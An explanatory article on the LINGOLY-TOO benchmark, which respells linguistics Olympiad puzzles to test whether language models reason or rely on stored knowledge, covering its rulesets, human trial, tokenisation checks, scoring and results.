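# LINGOLY-TOO: testing language models' reasoning with respelled linguistics puzzles

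## Linguistics puzzles as a test of reasoning

LINGOLY-TOO is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, for measuring how well large language models reason. These models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The questions come from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad (UKLO), a contest in which school students work out the rules of unfamiliar languages. A team led by the Reasoning with Machines Lab at the University of Oxford built the benchmark by respelling the foreign words in each puzzle. The respelling should prevent a model from using what it already knows about the language, without changing the steps needed to solve the puzzle.

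Models do worse on the respelled puzzles than on the originals. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude from this in *LINGOLY-TOO* that models often score well on reasoning tests by drawing on stored information, and that such scores overestimate their reasoning. Whether that follows depends on what a solver has to do to answer these puzzles and how a model might get the answers without doing it.

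### What the solver has to do

Setters of Linguistics Olympiad puzzles follow fairly strict conventions. *Rosetta Stone Linguistic Problems* (Bozhanov and Derzhanski, 2013), written by members of the problem committee of the International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL), gives two requirements. A puzzle must be self-sufficient, so that solvers need only what is on the page and ordinary school knowledge. It must also be unambiguous, so that only one plausible explanation fits the data.

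The standard type of linguistics puzzle gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language alongside their translations. Puzzle setters call the unfamiliar language Problemese and the language of the translations Solverese. The solver compares the pairs, works out a small grammar and vocabulary, and uses them to translate new expressions. Derzhanski named this type after the Rosetta Stone. It accounts for 18 of the 50 individual contest problems at the first ten IOLs.

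A short example from Turkish shows the method. *Evsiz* means "without a house", *tuzsuz* "without salt", *sütsüz* "without milk" and *kanatsız* "without wings". (In Turkish, *ö*, *ü* and the dotless *ı* are separate letters with their own sounds.) All four words end in *s*, a vowel and *z*, so that ending presumably means "without". This leaves *ev* for "house", *tuz* for "salt", *süt* for "milk" and *kanat* for "wing".

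The vowel in the ending is harder to work out. It depends on the last vowel of the noun but doesn't always copy it. The two vowels match in *tuzsuz* and *sütsüz*, but *e* goes with *i* in *evsiz*, and *a* goes with *ı* in *kanatsız*. The solver needs a few more words to find the pattern. The word *isimsiz*, "nameless", shows that *i* goes with *i*, and *sonsuz*, "endless", shows that *o* goes with *u*. With enough examples, the solver can sort the eight vowels of Turkish into four pairs, where both vowels in a pair take the same vowel in the ending.

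| Last vowel of the noun | Form of the suffix | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e or i | -siz | evsiz |
| o or u | -suz | tuzsuz |
| ö or ü | -süz | sütsüz |
| a or ı | -sız | kanatsız |

The vowels are paired by how people pronounce them. Both vowels in a pair have the same lip shape (rounded or spread) and tongue position (towards the front or back of the mouth). Linguists call this kind of agreement vowel harmony. A solver does not need to have heard of it, though saying the words aloud may help.

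The suffix appears in a real UKLO puzzle, Problem 5 in the contest's archive. UKLO's *Past challenge puzzles* credits it to Bozhanov and dates it to the first round of 2010. That year a North American contest, NACLO, set a puzzle on the same suffix, *Türkış Delıt* (2010), which shows roughly how much work a full sheet involves. It has thirteen words and two suffixes, one meaning "without" and one that names people by what they do, as in *balıkçı*, "fisherman". The solver needs both, because the regular words for "without" show only four of the eight vowels before the suffix, and the evidence for the other four comes from words such as *gözcü*, "sentry". Two other words, *ikbalsiz* and *takatsiz*, break the rule, because *a* should be followed by *-sız*. The first task is to identify them as words built on foreign stems, which requires a fairly exact idea of the rule. Later the solver gets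 two new nouns, *dil* for "language" and *kalıp* for "form", and has to produce *dilsiz*, "mute", and *kalıpsız*, "shapeless".

Setters want that last step to be good evidence that the solver has found the rule. Bozhanov and Derzhanski advise against tasks that solvers could do by simple analogy with the data. They also recommend test-solving a puzzle to catch what they call parasitic solutions, which are rules that fit all the data but are wrong about the language. An early draft of an IOL puzzle on Inuktitut had this flaw. A solver could conclude that a certain construction appeared whenever the verb began with a vowel, when the meaning of the object actually triggered it. The setters fixed this by adding an example with a verb that began with a consonant.

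These precautions don't work if the solver already knows the language. A Turkish speaker asked for "mute" can write *dilsiz* without looking at the thirteen words. A model trained on a lot of Turkish text can do the same, and the marker can't tell from the answer whether the model worked it out or already knew the word.

### Knowledge, memorisation and contamination

Khouja and colleagues define reasoning as the ability to apply abstract rules to reach new judgments. They hold that a test measures reasoning only if reasoning is both sufficient and necessary for success. Olympiad puzzles are self-contained by convention, so reasoning well enough is sufficient to solve them. It is not necessary if the solver can reach the answer another way, and models have at least two other ways to do so.

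One is *knowledge*, which here means what a model has stored about a language or the world and can use without consulting the puzzle's examples. LINGOLY-TOO uses Welsh to illustrate this. GPT-5 can already translate between Welsh and English, so a puzzle that depends on deriving rules from Welsh sentences and their translations would be trivial for it. The paper acknowledges that such knowledge is generally useful. Anyone who wants a Turkish translation would prefer a model that knows Turkish to one that has to deduce it from thirteen words. Knowledge is a problem only when someone treats the puzzle score as a measure of deduction.

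The other route is *memorisation*, in which the test question was in the model's training data and the model reproduces the answer given there. A model trained on NACLO's published solutions, which pair "mute" with *dilsiz*, could answer that item correctly even if it had learned no other word of Turkish.

*Contamination* means that the training data contains the test's questions or answers. It makes memorisation possible but does not guarantee it, since a model may retain nothing useful from a page seen once in training. Contamination is hard to rule out for Olympiad puzzles because UKLO publishes its past puzzles and their answers on its website, free for classroom use.

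Knowledge and memorisation can overlap. A model that has read a Turkish grammar has gained knowledge, and one that has read the answer key may have memorised the answers, but one that has read a teacher's discussion of how to solve the UKLO puzzle falls somewhere in between. The distinction still matters because the two problems need different remedies. A setter could prevent memorisation by writing a new puzzle about Turkish and keeping it offline until the test, but a model could still use its knowledge of Turkish to solve it.

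### LingOly and the limits of rare languages

The obvious way to keep models from relying on prior knowledge is to choose languages they have seen little of in training. LINGOLY-TOO's predecessor, *LINGOLY* (Bean, Hellsten and colleagues, 2024), took this approach. It contains 1,133 problems in more than 90 languages, most of them "low-resource", meaning that little text in them exists for a model to train on. A "problem" here is evidently a single item to answer, since UKLO's numbering of its puzzles had reached only 220 by 2024. The items came in six formats and at five levels of difficulty.

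Bean and colleagues tested eleven models, and the best got 38.7% of the harder problems right. They also compared each model's score with a no-context baseline, which is its score when it gets the questions without the examples needed to solve them. Reasoning alone cannot produce an answer without those examples, so any correct answers must come from guessing or stored knowledge. The best model's score was a 24.7% improvement on its baseline, which puts the baseline at about 14% if the improvement is in percentage points.

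So choosing rare languages had reduced the problem without removing it. Bean and colleagues also found that models generally scored better when there was more text in the puzzle's language. If every puzzle is self-contained, it is not obvious why the amount of Turkish or Welsh on the internet should matter. Knowledge of the language would explain the pattern. Another possible explanation is that well-documented languages tend to be more like English, and Khouja and colleagues cite work in which models struggled more with languages less similar to English.

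Subtracting a baseline also solves only part of the problem. It corrects for questions a model can answer without seeing the examples. But a model that partly remembers a language might fail every question without the examples, yet need far fewer of them than a true beginner would. Subtracting the baseline would attribute all of that model's improvement to reasoning.

Rarity also becomes a weaker safeguard over time. Khouja and colleagues observe that low-resource languages are increasingly represented in training data, so a language that was obscure to one generation of models may not be to the next. Outsiders usually cannot check, because most leading developers do not publish their training data. The UKLO archive also includes puzzles on well-known languages such as Italian, Dutch, Finnish and Japanese, alongside rare ones such as Stodsde, which has about 4,000 speakers in Sichuan.

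### Changing the numbers in mathematics problems

Researchers who test mathematical reasoning had met the same difficulty and tried a different approach, keeping each question but varying its details. The best-known example uses GSM8K, a popular collection of over 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. They added conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as that a division should usually come out whole, and generated 50 versions from each template.

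Scores varied across versions even though the steps to the solution were identical. The small model Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 percentage points higher on the best of its 50 resulting test sets than on the worst. For 21 of the 25 models tested, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the range of scores on the variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues give contamination as one possible explanation, since some of the original questions may have been in the training data. They also suspect that the models were reproducing reasoning steps seen in training. The effect varied considerably between models, and GPT-4o's drop from the original questions was negligible.

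Khouja and colleagues cite this work as a forerunner but judge such small changes less effective, because the altered question still resembles questions the model may have seen before. Changing the numbers prevents a model from reusing a memorised answer, but it can still apply a memorised method, such as "add the first two figures, then multiply by the third". Applying a known rule to new numbers could also count as reasoning, depending on how new the problem has to be. Mirzadeh and colleagues include novelty in their definition of reasoning, to distinguish it from imitating steps already seen.

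This weakness is clearer in linguistics puzzles. The nearest equivalent of changing the numbers would be to ask for "nameless" instead of "mute", and a model that knows Turkish would answer either. Respelling changes the spelling of every ordinary Turkish word in the puzzle, including those in the examples and answers. The first version of *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Korgul and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as a combination of the two earlier approaches, using linguistics puzzles as the reasoning task and altered spelling to vary them.

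### Authors, versions and a change of title

Nine people wrote the paper. Jude Khouja, Lingyi Yang, Karolina Korgul and Simi Hellsten share first authorship, and Andrew Bean and Adam Mahdi share last authorship. The others are Vlad Neacșu, Harry Mayne and Ryan Othniel Kearns. Most are at Oxford. Bean, Hellsten and Mayne had worked on LingOly. Hellsten is affiliated with UKLO and has written dozens of its puzzles, and Neacșu is affiliated with the Asia-Pacific Linguistics Olympiad. The benchmark depends on that experience, because only someone who knows how a puzzle works can tell which spelling changes would break it.

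The team posted the first preprint in March 2025 and published the final paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. Between the two versions, they expanded the list of models from eleven to fifteen model variations, with GPT-5 among the additions. They also changed part of the title from "Disentangling Memorisation from Reasoning" to "Disentangling Reasoning from Knowledge".

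The new wording reflects a change in the argument. In the preprint, "memorisation" covers nearly any benefit from earlier exposure, including familiarity with a language in its normal spelling. The term therefore applies both to a model that knows Italian and to one that has seen the answers to an Italian puzzle. The final paper separates the two and emphasises knowledge of the language. Respelling alone cannot distinguish them, because it removes a word like *dilsiz* from the puzzle whether the model learned it from Turkish newspapers or from an answer key. Telling them apart required puzzles that no model could have seen, and for the final paper the researchers obtained five from the 2025 contest before anyone had put them online.

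## How a puzzle is respelled without changing its solution

Khouja and colleagues started with 82 UKLO puzzles containing 1,005 sub-questions, each with its own answer. They call the respelling *obfuscation*, a term from the contests, where setters sometimes disguise a language so that entrants can't look it up. Setters usually just remove the language's name and perhaps replace one common notation with another, as when a 2021 UKLO puzzle on Sauk wrote long vowels as *aa* instead of *â*. This is enough to prevent a successful web search, but someone who knows Sauk can still read the words. LINGOLY-TOO has to disguise the words even from a reader who knows the language.

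### Removing clues and marking the text

One member of the team prepared all 82 puzzles by hand. The annotator replaced each language's name with "Language X", adding "Language Y" and "Language Z" where a puzzle involved more than one, and deleted facts about places and cultures that were irrelevant to the solution. For example, the original Ulwa puzzle included the facts that the language is spoken in Nicaragua and has quite a few English loanwords. The edited version keeps only the fact about loanwords, because a solver can use it.

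The annotator then marked every stretch of Problemese, so that the software would respell those words and leave the English alone. The annotator also cleaned up the answer keys. UKLO's key for a puzzle on Ilokano prints one answer as *t(in)ak+takaw+da ida*, with symbols to help markers award partial credit. The benchmark instead scores by exact match, which gives credit only for an answer identical to the reference answer, so the annotator restored the plain form *tinaktakawda ida*.

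Two colleagues with Olympiad experience checked every puzzle. According to the first version of the paper, one chaired test development at UKLO and the other chaired the international jury of the Asia Pacific Linguistics Olympiad. The team also ran automated checks for further errors, and repeated both kinds of check on the finished data.

### Rulesets

For each puzzle, the experts wrote a *ruleset* listing which graphemes may be swapped with one another. A *grapheme* is a letter or group of letters that works as one unit of spelling, such as English *sh*. Identifying the graphemes takes some judgement. In Spanish, *ñ* is best treated as one unit, but *á* can be split into *a* and an accent.

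The experts then worked out which relationships between sounds a solver might need, and often preserved more than the official solution required. For instance, they never swapped vowels with consonants, which keeps the syllables consistent and lets solvers use a different method from the setter's.

A ruleset sorts the graphemes into four kinds of group.

| Group | What may move | Example | Possible arrangements |
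| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set | Any grapheme can replace any other | p, t, k | 6 |
| Table | Linked graphemes move together | p/b, t/d, k/g | 6 |
| Free-table | Linked groups move together, and graphemes can also change places within a group | m with p, b, f; n with t, d, s | 72 |
| Fixed set | Nothing | names, some loanwords, letters with a unique role | 1 |

The example table pairs consonants that the mouth forms in the same way, except that the vocal cords vibrate for *b*, *d* and *g* but not for *p*, *t* and *k*. If a language turns *p* into *b* wherever it turns *t* into *d*, the solver needs to see that these are the same change, so the respelling has to keep each letter with its partner. The three pairs can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. If the puzzle depends only on whether the vocal cords vibrate, the partners don't matter, and the experts can rearrange {p, t, k} and {b, d,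 g} separately, in 6 × 6 = 36 ways.

Free-tables handle looser links. English has *impossible* but *intolerable* because speakers make *m* and *p* with the lips and *n* and *t* with the tongue. In a puzzle about this kind of matching, *m* has to stay with the lip consonants and *n* with the tongue consonants, but the order within each group doesn't matter. The two groups can swap places or not, and the three consonants in each can be ordered in six ways, which gives 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 arrangements.

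### Sampling and replacement

A *permutation* is one choice of arrangement for every group in a ruleset, and each permutation produces one respelled version of the puzzle. The software randomly sampled up to six permutations per puzzle. It shifted the members of each group round in a single cycle to ensure that every grapheme outside the fixed set moved. Only two of the six arrangements of the p/b table qualify, because one changes nothing and three others leave one pair in place.

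Some puzzles allow fewer than six permutations, so the benchmark has 5,990 respelled sub-questions, 40 fewer than six versions of all 1,005 would give. All 40 missing ones belong to Breakthrough, UKLO's easiest level. With the originals, the total is 6,995. Khouja and colleagues group these into 1,203 questions, since a question on a UKLO sheet usually has several parts. The first version of the paper gives a total of 27,325, but its error tables show that this is the size of a larger set with 30 permutations per puzzle, which the team used for a few experiments.

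The software then replaces the graphemes in the puzzle and its answers. It reads each word from left to right and matches the longest grapheme it can, so it replaces *sh* as a unit rather than *s* and *h* separately.

### Respelling the Turkish puzzle

In the Turkish puzzle, four vowel pairs determine the form of the suffix for "without", so Khouja and colleagues' ruleset allows whole pairs to change places but never splits one. A valid permutation could therefore replace *e, i* with *o, u*; *o, u* with *ö, ü*; *ö, ü* with *a, ı*; and *a, ı* with *e, i*. The table below applies this permutation to six words and also shows the result of swapping only *e* and *u*. The consonants are left unchanged to make the vowels easier to follow.

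| Original | Meaning | Whole pairs moved | Only e and u swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| evsiz | without a house | ovsuz | uvsiz |
| isimsiz | nameless | usumsuz | isimsiz |
| tuzsuz | without salt | tüzsüz | tezsez |
| sonsuz | endless | sönsüz | sonsez |
| sütsüz | without milk | sıtsız | sütsüz |
| kanatsız | without wings | kenetsiz | kanatsız |

When the pairs move together, the rule stays the same. In the third column, *o* and *u* still take *-suz*, *ö* and *ü* still take *-süz*, and so on. A solver who notices that the vowels in each pair share a lip shape and tongue position can still use that fact.

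Swapping only *e* and *u* changes the rule, so that *u* and *i* take *-siz* while *o* and *e* take *-sez*. Speakers round their lips for *u* and spread them for *i*, so the sounds don't explain why these two vowels take the same suffix. A solver who saw examples of all eight vowels could still memorize which suffix each one takes, but a solver who saw only some of them could no longer use pronunciation to work out the rest. A model that solved the original and failed this version would have failed a harder puzzle, so its lower score would not show what it already knew of Turkish.

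Consonants can matter too. In NACLO's Turkish puzzle, the suffix for occupations begins with *ç* after a voiceless consonant, so a ruleset would have to preserve the distinction between voiced and voiceless consonants.

### Somali verbs

Problem 91 in the UKLO archive, on Somali verbs, needs a more complicated ruleset. The "I" form adds *-ay* to the root of the verb, and the "he/she/it" form adds *-tay*. The *t* in *-tay* becomes *d* after *q*, *c*, *x* and the apostrophe, which stand for consonants made far back in the mouth or throat. It merges with some other consonants: *l* and *t* become *sh*, *y* and *t* become *d*, *d* and *t* become *d*, and *dh* and *t* become *dh*.

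The ruleset leaves *t*, *d*, *dh* and *sh* unchanged, because no other family of consonants has the same relationships. The throat consonants form one set. *L* and *y* have special roles, but similar consonants could fill them equally well, so *l*, *r*, *w* and *y* form another set. The remaining consonants (*b*, *f*, *g*, *j*, *h*, *k*, *n* and *s*) form a third set, and the five vowels form a fourth.

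If a permutation turns *a* into *e*, *y* into *l*, and *l* into *r*, the two endings become *-el* and *-tel*. A root that ended in *l* now ends in *r*, so the solver has to discover that *r* and *t* merge into *sh*, just as *l* and *t* did in the original. Somali also shows why the software looks for the longest match. The permutation replaces *s* and *h* but keeps *sh* fixed, so replacing one letter at a time would break up *sh* and hide the merger.

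Even though each set must move in a single cycle, the Somali ruleset allows more than four million permutations. Other puzzles offer less freedom. Stodsde's sound system is so intricate that ten graphemes in its puzzle must stay fixed, so the respelled words look more like the originals.

Many UKLO puzzles come with pronunciation guides, and the team left these unchanged. The guide in a similar Somali puzzle (NACLO, 2016) describes *q* as a kind of *g* made at the back of the throat. A respelled word may use *q* where Somali has *x*, but a solver can still tell from the guide that *q* is a throat consonant.

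### Loanwords and names

Some words have to keep their spelling because solvers are meant to recognise them. A UKLO puzzle on Swedish asks which adjective is closely related to an English one with the same meaning. The answer is the word for "small", *lite-* or *lill-*, which is related to "little". Respelling it would make the question impossible to answer. A puzzle on Taa can be solved without recognising any words, but many contestants got started by guessing that *bòkòsè* was borrowed from "box". Khouja and colleagues preserved words like these and respelled those whose resemblance to English didn't help solve the puzzle.

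They also kept the names of people, gods and sacred places. They mention this in their ethics statement alongside the interests of the communities who speak the languages, so they seem to have done it partly out of respect. They kept other place names where possible, unless a name would identify the language. The remaining names and loanwords might still give a model a hint about where a language comes from, which is a drawback of keeping the puzzles solvable.

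### Are the respelled puzzles harder?

A respelling ruleset can preserve every step of a solution and still make the puzzle harder to solve. If it does, some of the fall in models' scores comes from the added difficulty, not from the models being unable to use what they already know about the language.

The experts may have overlooked a relationship between sounds. If so, respelling would lower models' scores most on puzzles about sound systems. In the first version of the paper, Khouja and colleagues sorted the puzzles by linguistic subject and found a roughly even effect, except on number puzzles, which models did badly on even in the original spelling. The effect may have been larger on puzzles about compound words, which the team tentatively attributes to dictionaries being more common than grammars in training data. Because sound puzzles did not stand out, a widespread error in the rulesets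 is unlikely, though individual puzzles could still have one.

The team also asked two IOL medallists from outside the project to audit respelled versions of six puzzles. Both confirmed that the same reasoning steps still led to the solution. One thought the respelled puzzles were marginally harder because the languages looked less familiar, and the other thought they would be equally hard for a newcomer. Both found the new spellings disorienting because they knew the original puzzles. Knowing the originals helped them check that the solutions still worked, but made them less reliable judges of how hard the puzzles would be to solve for the first time.

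The team ran a randomised trial with 172 people on the same six puzzles to measure how difficult the puzzles are for newcomers. The participants spoke only English and had at least an undergraduate degree. Each had up to 45 minutes to solve one puzzle, either in the original spelling or respelled. The puzzles came from UKLO's two easiest levels, which are intended for children aged 10 to 14. The team changed some of the words so that participants could not look up the published answers.

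People averaged 21.7% on the original puzzles and 16.0% on the respelled ones. A regression that adjusted for the number of people given each puzzle estimated the effect of respelling at −5.8 percentage points (p = 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). The first version of the paper also reports a 95% confidence interval from −11.8 to +0.2 points. A one-sided test comparing the two distributions of scores gave p = 0.041. Respelling probably made the puzzles somewhat harder for these people, but the trial was too small to show by how much.

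The low scores are a bigger problem, because the score of someone who can't solve the original puzzle can't fall much when the spelling changes. Random guessing would have earned 9.2% on average, and half the participants scored below the guessing level for their puzzle. The trial therefore can't show how respelling affects people who are good at these puzzles, or how it affects the harder levels. The two easiest levels supply only about a seventh of the benchmark's original sub-questions.

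Khouja and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar spellings may have discouraged people, who spent slightly less time on the respelled puzzles (p = 0.071). Knowledge of English may also have helped with some of the original puzzles. The Umbrian puzzle, for example, included Latin words such as *populum*, which resembles "population". Removing suspected cheats and careless answers hardly changed the estimate.

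### People and models on the same six puzzles

Khouja and colleagues give two different figures for how much the models' average score fell on these puzzles. In the main text, it fell from 0.45 to 0.37, or 8.6 points before rounding. In the appendix, it fell from 27.8% to 15.0%, about twice the drop for people. They don't explain the difference, but the appendix averages over all the models in the study, so the main text may use a stronger set of models. According to the main text, the scores of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, fell about as much as people's did.

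The appendix also gives the results for each puzzle, in per cent:

| Puzzle | People, original | People, respelled | Models, original | Models, respelled | Random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warlpiri | 39.9 | 44.6 | 46.7 | 27.7 | 20.8 |
| Umbrian | 18.7 | 11.5 | 30.0 | 18.7 | 0.0 |
| Kabyle | 27.7 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 19.6 | 5.0 |
| Tariana | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| Ligurian | 22.9 | 24.8 | 44.8 | 16.9 | 28.6 |
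| Amele | 15.0 | 3.3 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| All | 21.7 | 16.0 | 27.8 | 15.0 | 9.2 |

Much of the difference comes from Ligurian, a Romance language of northern Italy whose word for "pasta" is *pásta*. When the spelling changed, models lost 28 points on it, while people gained two. This fits the idea that models were using their knowledge of related languages. Without Ligurian, the average drop is about 9.8 points for models and 7.4 for people. On Kabyle and Amele, people lost more than models. Only 13 to 15 people took each version of a puzzle, so the comparisons for individual languages aren't reliable.

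The comparison gives some support to the claim that models' scores drop more than unfamiliar spelling alone would explain, but only when the average includes all the models. For reasoning models, a drop the same size as people's could be due entirely to the unfamiliar spelling.

### Tokenisation

Respelling could also cause a problem for language models that people don't have, because models don't read text letter by letter. A program called a tokeniser first divides the text into chunks, or *tokens*, and common letter sequences usually get a token of their own. Because respelling produces unusual sequences, the tokeniser may divide words in unhelpful places, for example by putting the end of a noun and the start of its suffix in the same token. Scores could then fall even if the model had no prior knowledge of the language.

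Khouja and colleagues tested this on Aya 23 35B, Cohere's model for 23 languages. They compared ordinary tokenisation with putting a dash between letters and with making each character its own token. If badly placed cuts were hurting the model, separating the letters should have raised its score on the respelled puzzles.

| Exact match | Ordinary tokens | Dashes between letters | One token per character |
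| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original puzzles | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.053 |
| Respelled puzzles | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.035 |

Scores went down instead. The researchers conclude that tokenisation alone does not explain the drop after respelling, and say that a marked drop remained under every method. That fits poorly with the figures for dashes, where the gap between original and respelled puzzles shrank from 0.037 to 0.006 because the model did worse on the originals. A model may rely on familiar tokens to recognise a language it knows. If so, changing the tokens also removes some of its knowledge, and the test can't separate the two effects.

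Aya was also a weak model to test, since it got fewer than one answer in ten right under any condition. The altered tokenisations also produced more unreadable outputs, about 290 out of 10,765 compared with 32. That probably made little difference because the model was rarely right anyway, but it suggests that the altered input disrupted the model. Separating letters can in itself worsen performance. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) describes logic problems in which random strings of four to eight letters replaced the names of relations. ChatGPT's tokeniser often split these strings into single letters, and the model did worse with them than with short labels such as "r1".

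More recent evidence suggests that strange strings need not lower scores much. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested models on working out successive states of a game from its written rules, with the terms in those rules disguised. Scores fell only mildly. Of the three disguises, random strings lowered scores the least, and real dictionary words with unrelated meanings lowered them the most. Respelling can accidentally create such words. In the Turkish example, *kanat* ("wing") becomes *kenet*, a real Turkish word for a clamp. This could mislead a model that knows Turkish, but a beginner would not notice it.

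## Scores before and after respelling

Khouja and colleagues tested the models on the original and respelled versions of each puzzle, one question at a time. Each prompt contained the whole puzzle sheet, followed by one question and all its sub-questions. It also included an instruction to rely only on reasoning about the information on the sheet, so a model that used its knowledge of Welsh was not following the instructions.

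### From answers to scores

Let L(i, j, k, p) be the exact-match mark, 1 or 0, for sub-question k of question j in puzzle i. The last letter, p, stands for the version, where 0 is the original and 1 to 6 are the respellings. If a question has m sub-questions, its score in the original spelling is the share that the model gets right:

og(i, j) = (1/m) Σₖ L(i, j, k, 0)

Its obfuscated score is the same share averaged over the six respellings:

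obf(i, j) = (1/6m) Σₚ Σₖ L(i, j, k, p), for p = 1 to 6

Its robust score uses only the version on which the model did worst:

rob(i, j) = (1/m) minₚ Σₖ L(i, j, k, p)

The team then averages the questions within each puzzle and, last of all, the 82 puzzles. If puzzle i has nᵢ questions, the original score for the whole benchmark is

M_og = (1/82) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ og(i, j)

The formulas for M_obf and M_rob are the same, with obf or rob in place of og.

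Suppose a question has four sub-questions. A model gets all four right in the original version, and 4, 3, 3, 2, 4 and 2 right in the six respelled versions. Its original score is 4/4 = 1.00. Its obfuscated score is 18 right answers out of 24, or 0.75. Its robust score is 2/4 = 0.50, from the two versions where it got half right.

The order of averaging affects the result. If a puzzle has two questions, one with a single sub-question that the model gets right and one with nine that it gets wrong, the puzzle scores 0.5, although the model answered only one sub-question in ten correctly. Every puzzle also counts equally, however long it is, so the weight of the two hardest levels in the final score depends on how many puzzles they contain, not on their 72% share of the original sub-questions.

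The robust score is based on a model's worst result on each question across the versions of a puzzle. A model might do worst on the first question in one respelling and on the second question in another, so its robust score can be lower than its score on any single version.

### Why only exact answers count

Exact match is a harsh rule, and Khouja and colleagues chose it because the right answer is often a small change to a word already on the sheet. In one item of the Ulwa puzzle, the task is to translate "your iguana", where "your" is plural. The word for "iguana" on the sheet is *kahma*, and the marker *-mana-* goes inside it to make *kahmanama*. Claude Opus 4.1 answered *kahmana*, which has the wrong form of the possessive in the wrong place.

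That answer is two letters short of the correct nine-letter answer. A scoring rule based on how many letters need changing would give it 78%, and would give 56% to a model that just copied *kahma* from the sheet. The same objection applies to chrF, a common measure for translations that gives credit for shared sequences of letters.

Exact match scores a near miss the same as a blank, so a model that works out the right marker but misplaces it gets no marks. This could also affect the comparison between spellings, because a model that finds the rule may be more likely to miscopy a letter in a respelled word than in a familiar one. Exact match doesn't measure how much of the drop comes from these copying errors.

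Human marking gives some idea of what exact match misses. For *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026), members of the IOL jury marked models' answers to that year's contest puzzles. Exact-match scores were 11 to 16 points below the jury's marks for the two strongest systems and 3 to 7 points above them for two weaker ones. The jury also marked explanations and gave harder problems more weight, so exact match accounts for only part of these differences. Both methods ranked the four systems in the same order, which suggests that exact match is better for comparing models than for judging how much of a puzzle a model understood.

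### Overall results

In March 2025, Khouja and colleagues reported results for eleven models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest on the respelled puzzles, with 0.43, followed by o1-preview (0.32) and o3-mini (0.31). DeepSeek R1 was the best open model, with 0.27.

In the ICLR 2026 paper, the best models scored about 0.59 on the original puzzles. The highest score after respelling was GPT-5's 0.48, 11 points (nearly a fifth) lower. People lost about 6 points in the team's trial, though on much easier puzzles.

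The researchers also checked whether the original versions scored higher by luck. They assembled 500 test sets, each with one randomly chosen version of every puzzle. If spelling made no difference, the score on the all-original set would usually fall somewhere in the middle of the scores on those 500 sets. It was consistently at the high end, so chance is a poor explanation for the average drop.

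A separate run of three models, reported in the documentation of Inspect Evals, supports this. Inspect Evals is an open library of model tests hosted by the UK government, and it includes both LINGOLY-TOO and the earlier benchmark by Bean and colleagues. The table compares the library's June 2025 results with those on LINGOLY-TOO's public leaderboard. "Low" means that o3-mini was set to reason only briefly.

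| Model | Leaderboard, original | Leaderboard, respelled | Drop | Re-run, original | Re-run, respelled | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.314 | 0.156 | 0.158 | 0.358 | 0.196 | 0.162 |
| o3-mini (low) | 0.250 | 0.122 | 0.128 | 0.244 | 0.138 | 0.106 |
| Phi-4 | 0.181 | 0.110 | 0.071 | 0.195 | 0.126 | 0.069 |

Individual scores differed by up to 0.044 between the two runs, which the documentation attributes to randomness and differences in how the software calls the models. The drops changed by at most 0.022. The drop therefore looks repeatable, but a gap of a few points between two models may mean little. GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the final paper, 0.48 to 0.44, is about as large as the difference between GPT-4o's two results.

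GPT-4o and o3-mini (low) lost around half of their original scores, a much larger share than the best models lost.

The newest model in the published table is an August 2025 version of GPT-5. In August 2025, the scores that Khouja and colleagues had posted on the leaderboard still dated from about March. The paper describes the benchmark as far from saturated, which was true of the models it covers. It may not be true of newer ones, since Claude Opus 4.8 earned the equivalent of a gold medal on the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad puzzles.

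### More reasoning and harder puzzles

Models did much better when they reasoned at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 on the respelled puzzles with its thinking mode on and 0.30 with it off. The gap was wider for o3-mini, which scored 0.31 on its high reasoning setting and 0.13 on its low one.

Empty answers explain part of the gap between o3-mini's scores on the low and high settings. On the low setting, 1,208 of its 6,995 answers were empty because it used up its text allowance on reasoning before reaching an answer. Empty answers count as wrong. If they were spread evenly over the puzzles, leaving them out would raise its score from 0.13 to about 0.16, still only half its score on the high setting. GPT-5 left 225 answers empty, which could have lowered its score by about 0.03 at most.

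For the first version of the paper, Khouja and colleagues tried merely asking models to reason step by step. They found no improvement, so they dropped the instruction from the prompt. The benefit of extra reasoning seems to depend on training a model to use it.

Difficulty affected scores even more. On respelled puzzles from Breakthrough, the easiest level, GPT-5 scored 0.81 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.75. On Round 2, the hardest, GPT-5 scored about 0.31 and Claude slightly less. A model with an overall score of 0.48 therefore solved most of the easy material and failed most of the hard material. The pattern was less clear for weaker models, probably because they scored close to zero on most levels.

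The first version of the paper compares how difficult the puzzles were for o1-preview before and after respelling. The easiest levels in the original spelling remained the easiest, and Round 2 remained the hardest. This is expected if the rulesets preserved the puzzles' structure, but respelling could still have made every level modestly harder.

### Which languages lose most

For a single puzzle, the researchers subtract the original score from the score on a respelled version. A negative result means the model did worse after respelling. The average over all models and respellings was −0.59 for the Japanese and Finnish puzzles and −0.57 for the Italian one. All three are major languages with plenty of text for a model to learn from.

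The first version of the paper reported smaller drops, 0.36 for Finnish and 0.32 for Italian. A score can't fall by more than its starting value, so the scores of the weaker models of early 2025 had less room to fall. The later models must have averaged at least 0.59 on the Japanese and Finnish puzzles in the original spelling. The larger drops may only mean that newer models had become better at the original puzzles.

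Scores were higher on some respelled versions of the Navajo and Tadaksahak puzzles than on the originals. This could easily be chance. A puzzle has about 12 sub-questions on average, so one extra correct answer can raise a model's score on one version by about 8 points.

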